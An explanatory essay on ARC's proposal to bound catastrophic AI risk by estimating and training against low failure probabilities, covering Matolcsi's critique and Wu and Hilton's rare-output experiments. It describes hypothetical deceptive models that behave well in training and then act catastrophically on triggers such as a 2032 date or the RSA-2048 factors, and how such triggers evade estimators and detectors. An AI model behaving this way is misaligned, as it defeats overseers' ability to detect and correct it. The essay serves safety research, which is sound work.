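# Whether probability estimates must be meaningful to bound catastrophic risk in the worst case

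## Worst-case bounds and what a probability can mean

A worst-case bound is a guarantee that holds for every input or situation in a stated class, not only on average. AI safety researchers look for such bounds on catastrophes, outcomes so bad and irreversible that they must not happen even once. Several proposed methods use an estimate of the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Engineers can read this estimate as a claim about how likely a catastrophe is, or treat it only as a score to reduce during training.

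In May 2025, David Matolcsi argued that reducing an estimated probability of catastrophe may help in practice, even if the estimate is not a real probability of anything. But he said that a worst-case guarantee eventually needs probabilities with real meaning, because otherwise they do not bound the risk. Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align future AI systems with human interests, from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, he published a sceptical series on ARC's plans, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC referred its readers to the series in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

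Whether he is right depends a lot on what "real meaning" has to include. People use "probability of catastrophe" to mean several different things, and some of them don't bound the risk.

### Average case and worst case

Sorting is the textbook example of how average and worst cases can differ. Quicksort, a standard algorithm, picks one item as a pivot, splits the others into smaller and larger, and repeats the procedure on each part. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons. If it always takes the first item as its pivot and the list is already sorted, every split leaves one side empty, and the count rises to about 500 billion. The average is accurate for random orderings, but someone whose lists tend to be sorted already can't rely on it.

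Engineers who run large websites often use a target between the average and the worst case. As a comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes, they measure percentiles, such as the response time that 99 in 100 requests stay within. This is sensible for web page speed, but applied to catastrophic risk it would ignore the worst 1 in 100 cases, which might include the catastrophe.

Developers normally train a neural network to do well on average over its training data, which can leave rare, very harmful behaviour almost unchanged. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project description. The assistant may nearly always give good advice but, for some description, suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour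 that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and does not use it for terrible but lesser harms such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

The common remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model not to fail on them. The search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't rule out failures it didn't find. Users may stumble on inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the red team had, and a sufficiently capable model may behave well because it detects signs that it is in training.

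### Why one in a billion is not small

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one query in a billion, and users send it ten billion queries. The expected number of failures is

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10.

If the queries are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000.

Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so ten billion queries was only four days' traffic. OpenAI has since put the number of active users at 1.2 billion, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Much recent work on rare failures starts from this scale, including *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier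 and colleagues, 2026).

The figure of ten holds whether or not failures are independent, but the figure of one in 22,000 assumes that they are, and real failures may well come in clusters. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model might go years without failing and then fail on a great many queries in one day. Its average failure rate over the whole period would be too high for those years and too low for that day. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs that developers use for training or testing and those that the model receives in use. Hilton considers it the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, since a failure too rare to show up in testing can become much more common afterwards.

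Plain testing becomes impractical long before it can bound a failure probability at one in a billion. If a model has failure probability p on random test inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Low probability estimation aims to estimate the chance of an output too rare to appear in any feasible number of random samples.

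### Five things a number between 0 and 1 can be

Write M for the model and x for an input. Let C be a catastrophe detector, a procedure that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. An input distribution D is a stated rule for drawing inputs. The failure probability under D, as the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines it, is then

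P_D = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The formula is unambiguous. The number that somebody writes down next to it can nevertheless be any of the following.

- A frequency in the world: about one ChatGPT message in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025.
- A fact about a fixed program under a stated input distribution: a certain logical formula comes out true on exactly 5/8 of random settings of its variables.
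- A credence, or degree of belief: someone who has not looked up the trillionth digit of π gives a 50% chance that it is even.
- A chance created by the designer's own random draws: an auditor whose random number generator selects one log in a hundred reads any given log with probability 1%.
- A mere score: a regression rates one program at 0.03 and another at −0.2.

Only measurement can establish a frequency in the world. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that studying a network's weights will not reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Such a frequency can also change from one month to the next.

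The 5/8 comes from a small example in ARC's essay on tail risk, a formula with five true-or-false variables and three clauses that must all hold. Each clause fails on 4 of the 32 possible settings and no two clauses fail together, so 20 settings remain, and 20/32 is 5/8. This number doesn't depend on users' habits or anyone's opinion. A different rule for drawing the settings would give a different number, but it would be equally definite. For large formulas, though, computer scientists believe that even approximating the number is intractable, so people use shortcuts. One shortcut treats the clauses as independent and multiplies their separate probabilities, which here gives (7/8)³, or about 0.67. That is close to the true value of 0.625, but the method gives no way to tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

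ARC explains a credence about a settled mathematical fact, such as whether a particular digit of π is even, as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Another example, from the essay on tail risk, involves a program with N possible inputs. The program is equally likely to be safe on all of them or catastrophic on exactly one, and nobody can work out which in reasonable time. A sensible estimate of its failure probability on a random input is 1/(2N). The true value is either 0 or 1/N, so the estimate is a good credence even though it is certain to differ from the true value.

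Random draws made by the designer are more dependable, because the designer controls the source of randomness. Suppose a circuit's output averages 0.49 where a rough argument predicts 0.5. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, about 10,000 random inputs are enough to detect the discrepancy, however strange the circuit is. Because the designer chose the inputs at random, they are very likely to be representative. Quantilizers, AI systems that pick actions at random from a distribution the designer trusts, rely on the same kind of control.

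ARC describes a real example of such a regression, which combines several rough estimates of how often a formula is true. On random formulas it has a lower average squared error than a simpler method, but its results can fall below 0 or above 1. Cutting them off at 0 and 1 would make them look like probabilities without changing what they refer to.

A failure probability in deployment mixes two items from this list. Let f(x) = C(M(x)), which is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, and let Q be the deployment distribution, the inputs the system actually meets in use. Then

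P_Q = the sum over all x of Q(x) · f(x).

Q(x) is a frequency in the world that nobody fully knows in advance, while f(x) is a fact about the program. A language model's output is partly random, but f stays at 0 or 1 if the random seed is counted as part of the input. Two short derivations show how much worst-case reasoning can achieve without Q.

### Ruling out failure on every input

A model is safe on every input exactly when its failure probability is zero under every distribution. If f(x) is 0 for every input, its average is 0 under any distribution. If f(x) is 1 for at least one input, the failure probability is 1 under the distribution that always produces that input. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general form of this result, in which the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the worst loss at any point of the set.

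Estimates are rarely exactly zero, so a version with a threshold is more useful. Take a family of distributions such that each input of concern has probability at least d under some member. Suppose the model's failure probability under each member has a proven upper bound below d. Then the model fails on none of the inputs of concern. If it failed on one, its failure probability would be at least d under the member that gives that input probability at least d, which contradicts the bound.

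The bounds need not be tiny. If d is one in a million, a bound of one in two million is enough to show that these failures do not exist, a conclusion that contains no probability.

The hard part is coverage, which requires each input to have probability at least d under some distribution in the family. The simplest family contains only the uniform distribution, which covers all N inputs but gives each a probability of only 1/N. For inputs 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence, N is roughly 10^301, so the bound would have to be below 10^(−301). A larger d requires more distributions. Since probabilities sum to 1, one distribution can give probability d or more to at most 1/d inputs, so covering N inputs takes at least N × d distributions. At d = one in a million, that is still around 10^295, too many to check one by one, so the bound would have to come from an argument about the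 whole family at once.

The alternative is to rule out failure on fewer inputs. If those inputs make up all but a share ε of real traffic, the deployment risk is at most ε. This bound again depends on a claim about the world, in this case about what real traffic will contain. To guarantee fewer than one expected failure in ten billion queries, ε has to be below one in ten billion. Some inputs are also nearly impossible to cover. A deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet, an example that ARC raises against its own approach. Any distribution a tester can write down today gives that solution next to no probability.

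### Carrying a test result into deployment

Partial knowledge of deployment allows a less extreme bound. Let T be the distribution of test inputs, and suppose that no input is more than K times likelier in deployment than in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ K · T(x) for every x. The quotient Q(x)/T(x) is the density ratio. Replacing Q(x) by the larger K · T(x) in the sum above gives

P_Q ≤ K · P_T.

Deployment risk is at most K times test risk. If K is 1,000 and test risk is one in a billion, deployment risk is at most one in a million. Over ten billion queries, that means up to 10,000 expected failures, compared with ten at the test rate. To guarantee fewer than one expected failure, test risk would have to be below one in ten trillion.

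Some distributions within the limit K actually reach the bound. In finance, this worst case is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the distributions behind it by the condition q_i ≤ p_i/α, which is the density-ratio condition with K = 1/α. For K = 1,000, the relevant share is the worst thousandth of test inputs. Failures make up a billionth of the test distribution and therefore a millionth of that worst thousandth, which again gives one in a million.

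Knowing more about deployment gives a tighter bound. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) covers the case in which only a share ε of the probability can move, within the same limit K. If 99% of traffic looks like the tests and the other 1% may shift by a factor of up to 1,000, the worst deployment risk is 0.99 × 10^(−9) + 0.01 × 10^(−6), or about 1.1 in a hundred million, which is 110 expected failures over ten billion queries.

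Any value of K is itself a claim about the world, though a much weaker one than a full description of Q. K can also be infinite. If no test input contains a date in 2032, the ratio has no upper limit for inputs that do, and the clean test record provides no evidence about them.

### What both derivations still require

Worst-case reasoning can thus replace knowledge of the deployment distribution, completely in the first derivation and up to the factor K in the second. But both derivations assume a true upper bound on the model's failure probability under the distributions they use, and neither corrects a bound that is too low.

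Even a sensible estimate can mislead in this way, as the program with N inputs shows. Under the uniform distribution, each input has probability d = 1/N. The estimate of 1/(2N) is below d, so anyone who mistook it for a valid upper bound would conclude that the program is safe on every input, which is false half the time. The same mistake invalidates the second derivation. If a score is one in a billion but the true test risk is one in 100,000, then with K = 1,000 the deployment risk may be as high as 1%.

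The derivations still don't require an estimate to be accurate. An estimate that is a thousand times too high works if it stays below the threshold. Even an arbitrary score becomes usable if someone can prove that the true probability never exceeds, say, fifty times the score. That proof gives the score its meaning by making fifty times the score a valid upper bound.

The detector C must also be accurate, because f(x) measures what C flags, not what happens in the world. ARC's default plan is to build C from a weaker, trusted model that runs for longer. If a stronger model finds catastrophic actions that the weaker one cannot detect, catastrophes will happen even though the bound on f is true.

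Training is also a reason to be stricter about the model than about its inputs, because it has shaped the model's parameters to look good to developers, and possibly to fool them. Nobody has optimised the public's habits for that purpose, so ARC accepts ordinary sampling for learning about input data but not for learning about the model. The distinction matters more under ARC's proposal to train a model against its own estimated probability of catastrophe, because the optimisation then acts directly on the estimate that is supposed to provide the bound.

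## Training a model against an estimated probability of catastrophe

ARC proposes training a model to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe, much as developers train models to reduce an ordinary error rate. An attacker looks for situations in which the model might cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model to behave well in them. Unlike a red team, this attacker does not have to find an input on which the model actually fails.

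### The detector, the model and the input distribution

The scheme uses a catastrophe detector C, a model M and an input distribution D. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure as follows.

1. Developers build C, for example from several copies of a language model that together investigate whether an output is suspicious.
2. An attacker, which may itself be a training procedure, adjusts D to raise the expected value of C(M(x)).
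3. At the same time, developers adjust M to lower that expected value.

Since C outputs only 0 or 1, its expected value over D is simply the failure probability P_D. In symbols, the scheme aims at

min over M of max over D of E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Running C on every output in deployment and blocking whatever it flags would be simpler than training M against C, but C may take much longer to run than M, and in an emergency blocking an action can itself be catastrophic if no safe alternative exists. Training moves C's computation to before deployment.

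If a failing input existed, an attacker with unlimited resources would put all of D's weight on it, but a real attacker doesn't know which inputs fail and so has to spread D over many candidates.

Spreading D makes failures under it too rare for random sampling to work. In ARC's illustration, C flags an output only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million drawn from D. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability (10^(−6))³ = 10^(−18). Finding one such case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three rates separately and multiplying them would take about three million.

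### Relaxing the attacker's task

Ordinary adversarial training requires a concrete input x with C(M(x)) = 1. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, looked for ways around this requirement. He pointed out that however hard developers test, they will miss some failures that are too hard to find. He suggested, among other things, letting the attacker control part of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs, within limits, since an attacker with too much freedom can make any model fail. He also noted that a certificate of safety against such relaxed attacks might have a statistical meaning and would no longer be a traditional guarantee.

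Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a version of the idea in 2019, called relaxed adversarial training. "Relaxed" is used in the mathematical sense of replacing a hard search problem with an easier one that accepts more answers. The Alignment Research Center expects its estimates of failure probability to provide such relaxations, with a distribution in place of the failing input.

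To trigger the model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, an attacker who needs a concrete input must produce documents that a capable model would accept as coming from 2032. Changing the dates on today's newspaper articles probably isn't enough, because other details would give them away. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the attacker can't fake. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, so the attacker inserts random names, and does the same for other details. Nearly all the resulting documents are unconvincing, but D may now include a few that would fool the model. An estimator might find, say, three neurons that each check one detail and together set off the bad behaviour. Developers could then remove the behaviour without anyone having written a convincing document.

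A red team that uses an AI system to rewrite training inputs already defines a distribution in this sense, because its procedure turns random numbers into inputs. Developers can run the procedure a million times to look for an input that makes the model fail. ARC would like them to be able to calculate the probability that the procedure produces such an input.

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that how much this method adds to adversarial training depends on the estimator. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's parameters, developers can lower it by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps. Importance sampling produces an estimate by drawing inputs from a distribution that makes failures more likely, then correcting for the bias. It has to find failing inputs before it can return anything above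 zero, so training against its estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training on those inputs. Other estimators fit a probability distribution to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, and extrapolate to cases too rare to sample. These can return a positive estimate even when nobody has found a failing input, so training against them can change a model that adversarial training would leave unchanged.

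The simplest version of the contest proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The attacker chooses the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximize the estimated probability that C outputs 1, and developers train M to lower it. The estimator calculates this probability by working out an approximate Gaussian for each successive layer of the network. ARC considers layer-by-layer methods fundamentally flawed, partly because they lose track of how earlier layers computed their values, but the example shows a complete round of training in which nobody needs a failing input. Latent adversarial training, an existing technique, also works without one by searching for changes to a model's activations that cause bad outputs. ARC compares it to assuming that activations are the usual ones plus random noise.

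### A forecast or a number to push down

Developers might use the estimate to forecast how often the model will fail in deployment, perhaps for a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). Or they might treat it as what Matolcsi calls "a number you can make go down".

He is pessimistic about forecasts because they depend on facts that are not in the model. Suppose we learn by analyzing a model that it behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if one in ten of the prompts with any one property also has the other two, the probability is 2 in 100,000, 2.5 million times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still have about an 80% chance of containing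 none with all three.

ARC answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he doubts it would help forecast erratic outbursts, because the model probably has no information about how often something will set them off.

If the estimated probability is only a training target, D no longer has to resemble real traffic, and most of this problem disappears. Matolcsi calls the idea promising because a better form of adversarial training could be very useful in practice if the triggers of bad behaviour are too rare to find, or if a scheming model has chosen them to be hard to find. He thinks experiments with far simpler tools than ARC has in mind could already help, but that a worst-case solution would eventually need "some real meaning to the probabilities to bound the risk".

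Matolcsi gives the reason only in that half-sentence, but it is easy to fill in. A training run shows that the estimated probability of catastrophe has fallen. To conclude that a catastrophe is unlikely, we have to infer the failure probability under D from the estimate, and then infer the risk in deployment from that probability. The second step doesn't require D to be realistic, provided that D gives every input of concern enough probability. The first step requires a known relation between the estimate and the failure probability under D. Without one, the final estimate is compatible with any level of risk.

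On this reading, his claim is weaker than it may sound, because the number only has to bound the probability of failure under a distribution that someone can relate to the real world.

### Whether the estimates can be good enough

According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. He has four worries about using probability estimates as a training target: good estimates may be impossible, attackers may be unable to construct suitable distributions, training may exploit errors in the estimates, and a deceptive model may wait for a signal that no distribution includes.

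Matolcsi worries most about the difficulty of estimation. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from an English dictionary, and we want to estimate the probability that it replies with at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that he sees no way to estimate their combined probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what is online. In ARC's experiments on small language models, estimators based on activations did worse than importance sampling.

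The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that it doesn't need precise estimates. It argues that catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model will almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. The estimates only have to separate these two kinds of model. Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one input in a trillion and a benign model on one in 10^30. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of up to a million in either direction, the deceptive model scores at least 10^(−18) and the benign one at most 10^(−24), so any threshold between those two numbers separates them.

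This standard is much lower than accuracy, which makes the ChatGPT example less damaging than it first appears. But the estimate still has to be meaningful. The threshold works only because somebody knows that the estimate is within a factor of a million of the true probability.

Telling the deceptive model from the benign one also requires false alarms to be rarer than deceptive slips. Some inputs may lead even a benign model to produce harmless outputs that C wrongly classifies as catastrophic, much as small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. ARC acknowledges that if false alarms were more common than the slips, nobody could distinguish the models. Suppose false alarms occur on one input in a billion for both models. The deceptive model's total is then 1.001 in a billion and the benign model's 1 in a billion, so the estimates would have to be accurate to about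 one part in a thousand. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident.

### Whether attackers can find the right distribution

Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard for the attacker to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic. The attacker would also have to predict that the model might misbehave on some input from that distribution, without being able to identify any particular input as suspect.

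Hilton's randomised newspaper articles partly address this, because only a few of them have to be convincing. ARC has also considered adding noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the inputs become uniformly distributed, but most failures on such inputs may be ones that no real user would trigger. An audience member at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training needs somebody to think of plausible situations, but said he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

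The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far left the attacker out of its mathematics. *Where did D go*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes this point about the principle guiding ARC's current research, that an estimator should do at least as well as random sampling. The formal statement of the principle assumes uniformly random inputs. ARC notes that a generative model can turn random bits into structured inputs, such as pictures of animals, and that the estimator can treat this generator and M as one large network. The post objects that this only moves the problem to the generator, which becomes another fixed part of the network, and nothing in the formal statement steers it towards the inputs that matter in deployment. The criticism seems to describe fairly what ARC has formalised, but it doesn't show that the attacker couldn't be added later.

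### Whether the estimates survive training

An estimate needs to be more reliable when it is used to train a model than when it is only used to measure risk, because training against any score can teach a model to get a better score without becoming safer. Matolcsi therefore wants the estimates to be very reliable on the distributions that the attacker constructs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees about the requirement. In 2026 one of its researchers described the goal as an "adversarially robust estimator", with the model trained until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. The estimator would follow the model's training and record each new structure as it forms in the weights, because the workings of a finished network might be too well hidden for anyone to analyse. This is a plausible defence, but ARC has yet to show that it works. The researcher wrote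 that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

The hardest case for the scheme is a trigger that nobody can write down in advance. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the security company RSA published as a challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly found. Anyone who had the primes could confirm them with a single multiplication. In an old example of Christiano's, which Matolcsi uses, an AI system behaves well until it sees the correct factors of RSA-2048 and then carries out a coup. People will eventually have enough computing power to find the factors, and the system will recognise them.

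The attacker can put random numbers into D, but a random 1,024-bit number is one of the factors with a probability of only about 10^(−308). Even a perfect estimator would give a risk of roughly that size, and Matolcsi expects noise in training to hide it. The 32-bit numbers often used in training can't represent anything much below 10^(−45), so the estimate would round to zero. Training on the logarithm of the estimate would avoid the rounding, but any other risk would still hide the coup's contribution. If other failures had a probability of 10^(−20), the coup would contribute only one part in 10^288 of the total.

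The Alignment Research Center replies that the attacker should be able to define D without sampling from it, and therefore requires a description of D flexible enough to include distributions that no computer can feasibly sample from. For example, "project descriptions that include the correct factors of RSA-2048" is a definite set of inputs, even though nobody can yet produce a member of it. Under a distribution restricted to that set, the model fails every time, so its failure probability is 1 instead of 10^(−308).

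Hilton gives a similar example with a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of bits and is practically impossible to run backwards. An attacker could specify "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" and leave the estimator to work from the description. An example from Wu and Hilton gives some reason to think that estimation can succeed where search fails. They consider a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input gives that output, because treating the hash as random gives 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77).

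The hash estimate is easy only because a hash looks random. For the RSA-2048 model, the estimator would have to deduce from the weights, without running M on an input that passes the test, that M multiplies two numbers, compares the product with RSA-2048 and attacks if they match. ARC states this requirement but gives no method for meeting it, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution in 2025. In the comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that seemed most serious, but added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

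A method for such distributions would also help only if the attacker thought of the trigger. A model might choose any of countless puzzles besides RSA-2048, or wait for a future event that it had predicted from obscure sociological principles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the latter example when it concedes that its ways of constructing D will miss some deceptive models. ARC hopes to handle these cases by understanding future inputs as well as the AI system does.

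Matolcsi mentions one way around the problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that seem harmless for an unusual reason. Such a detector could examine each input as it arrived, so nobody would have to foresee the factors. In the Alignment Research Center's fuller version of the scheme, it appears as a second detector A. Developers then train M to lower the expected value of

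max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

which is 1 if either detector raises an alarm. For now this is more a hope than a fallback. The researcher who described ARC's plans in 2026 could not begin to explain how anomaly detection would work, and had the impression that nobody else at the Alignment Research Center could either.

### What a target needs and what a bound needs

A good training target falls only when the true risk falls. It also responds to every kind of failure, because training won't reliably remove failures that don't affect the score. And it keeps both properties for the models that training produces, which may differ a lot from the model first used to check the estimator.

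None of this determines how large the score must be. A score that always equals the square root of the failure probability would work as a training target, since lowering one lowers the other. To bound the failure probability, the score must also have a known relation to it, but that relation can be loose if training can make the score small enough.

A valid upper bound on the probability of catastrophe can be useless as a training target. For example, 1 is an upper bound on every probability, but training cannot reduce it. ARC's scheme needs an estimate that is both a valid bound and a useful target, because developers have to lower the risk and also decide when to stop. Stopping when the estimate is "acceptably small" makes sense only if somebody can translate the estimate into a level of risk.

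### An estimator that is always 1,000 times too low

Suppose an estimator always returns one thousandth of the true failure probability. Model A fails on one input in a million and model B on one in 100 million. The estimates are one in a billion for A and one in 100 billion for B.

This estimator is an excellent training target. It correctly ranks B as safer and gets the ratio between the two probabilities right. Training against it moves the model's parameters in the same direction as training against the true probability would, and developers can compensate for its smaller values by taking larger steps.

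The estimates are badly misleading as bounds. For a billion queries drawn from the same distribution, they imply one expected failure from A and 0.01 from B, but the true expected numbers are 1,000 and 10. A developer who planned to release a model once its estimate implied less than one expected failure in a billion queries would release B.

Anyone who learned the factor of 1,000 could fully correct the estimates by multiplying them by it. Someone who knew only that the error was a constant factor could still conclude that an estimate of exactly zero means a true risk of exactly zero. This gives the estimates very little meaning, but it would support a worst-case guarantee if training could bring the estimate to exactly zero.

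### An estimator that misses a tenth of the risk

An estimator can also be nearly right before training and badly wrong afterwards. Suppose a model's true failure probability is one in a million, summed over many different failures. The estimator counts failures with a total probability of 9 in 10 million and misses the other 1 in 10 million, so before training its estimate is only 10% too low.

Training then reduces the registered failures a millionfold. It leaves the missed ones as they were, because removing them would not improve the score.

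| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9 in 10 million | 9 in 10 trillion |
| Risk that the estimator misses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| True risk | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10 million |
| Expected failures in a billion queries | 1,000 | about 100 |

The estimate has fallen a millionfold, but the true risk has fallen only about tenfold. Further training against the same estimate would achieve almost nothing, because the failures that the estimator registers now account for less than 0.001 expected failures per billion queries. The estimate used to be 10% too low and is now too low by a factor of about 110,000. The error grew because training removed the failures that the estimator could register, not because anyone changed the estimator or the model learned to fool it.

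The tenfold reduction is real, and it supports Matolcsi's view that a mere score can be useful. But testing the estimator before training would not have warned developers about the result. Even if they had measured its error at the start and multiplied every later estimate by 10/9 to correct for it, the final estimate would still have been wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

They would need a limit on the missed risk that holds for every model training might produce. Suppose someone proved, for a better estimator, that the total probability of the failures it misses never exceeds one in 100 billion. If training lowered its estimate to the same 9 in 10 trillion, the true risk would be at most the sum of the two, about 1.1 in 100 billion, which is about 0.01 expected failures in a billion queries. More than nine-tenths of this bound comes from the limit on missed failures, which further training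 against the estimate cannot lower.

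## Experiments that estimate rare language model outputs

To find out how much risk an estimator misses, researchers have to compare its estimates with true probabilities, which nobody can do for real catastrophes. Researchers have instead tested estimators on harmless outputs that are rare but still common enough to count with a lot of computation.

### Small models with known answers

Wu and Hilton built a test of this kind with three small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The models had one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest score, so each input had exactly one output. They chose a target token to stand in for a catastrophe and asked how often a random input makes the model output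 it.

The researchers drew inputs from eight distributions, including random English words, Spanish word fragments, pieces of Python code and strings of hexadecimal digits. They picked each token independently, so most of the inputs were gibberish. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They then selected 256 target tokens, each with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

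Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 (2^16) times. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times, so it would usually give an estimated probability of zero.

The probability in this test is determined by a fixed program and a stated input distribution. It doesn't correspond to how often the output occurs in ordinary use, because nobody types such inputs.

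### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution R that favours the target output. To correct for not drawing from D, it counts each input that produces the target as D(x)/R(x), its density ratio. With f(x) equal to 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise,

P_D = E[f(x) · D(x)/R(x)], with x drawn from R.

Suppose one input in a million from D produces the target, and R makes each of those inputs 100,000 times more likely. Then one input in ten from R produces the target. In a thousand runs on inputs from R, the target appears about 100 times. Weighting each appearance by 1/100,000 gives a total of about 0.001, and dividing that by the 1,000 runs gives an estimate of about one in a million.

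Finding a good R is difficult. Wu and Hilton tried a method that measures how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can't account for a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens match. They also tried a random walk through the inputs, which replaces one token at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. They adapted this walk from an algorithm that attackers use to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety training.

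Activation extrapolation needs only ordinary random inputs and fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on them. The simplest version measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score and assumes this shortfall follows a bell curve. If the shortfall averages 12 points with a standard deviation of 2, the target scores highest only when the shortfall is six standard deviations below average, which happens for about one in a billion inputs.

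A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the activations just before the final scores. It splits each set of activations into a component along a direction that makes the target more likely and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every component with every remainder, so 65,536 runs of the model yield about 4.3 billion synthetic sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these synthetic sets that would produce the target. When the two parts contribute equally, estimating an output with probability p takes only about 1/√p runs, or about 32,000 for a probability of one in a billion, but the pairing doesn't help when only one part matters.

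### Scoring estimates of tiny numbers

Squared error is a poor measure here. If the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is one in 100,000, the squared error is about 10^(−10), which looks excellent for an estimate that is 10,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

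loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A correct estimate has a loss of 0. If the true probability is one in 10 million and the estimate is one in 100 million, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. An estimate of one in a million, which is ten times too high, has a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. Underestimating by a factor of ten therefore gives almost five times the loss of overestimating by the same factor.

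The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest expectation. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model's failure probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. In a billion queries, these probabilities imply 1,000 and 10 failures. The best report is the average probability, 0.505 in a million, which implies 505 failures. Squared error on the logarithms is not a proper scoring rule, because the best report under it would be one in 10 million, which implies only 100 failures.

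These are the average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better. The constant guess represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

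Importance sampling performed best, but its estimates were rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if its estimates were all 3.8 times too low, or all 11 times too high. On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about five, compared with 14 for the constant guess. The random walk's accuracy also varied a lot between distributions. On the same model, its loss was 0.55 for a fixed template filled with random words, but 2.30 for strings of capitalised code fragments, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

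Many more runs improved QLD only up to a point, and it stayed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's main problem is its assumption of independence, which extra runs cannot fix.

### Why the less accurate method may train better

Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since only inputs that already produce the bad output contribute to the estimate. Conversely, any red-teaming method becomes an importance sampler if one can calculate its density ratios. Wu and Hilton therefore regard adversarial training as a special case of minimising an estimated probability.

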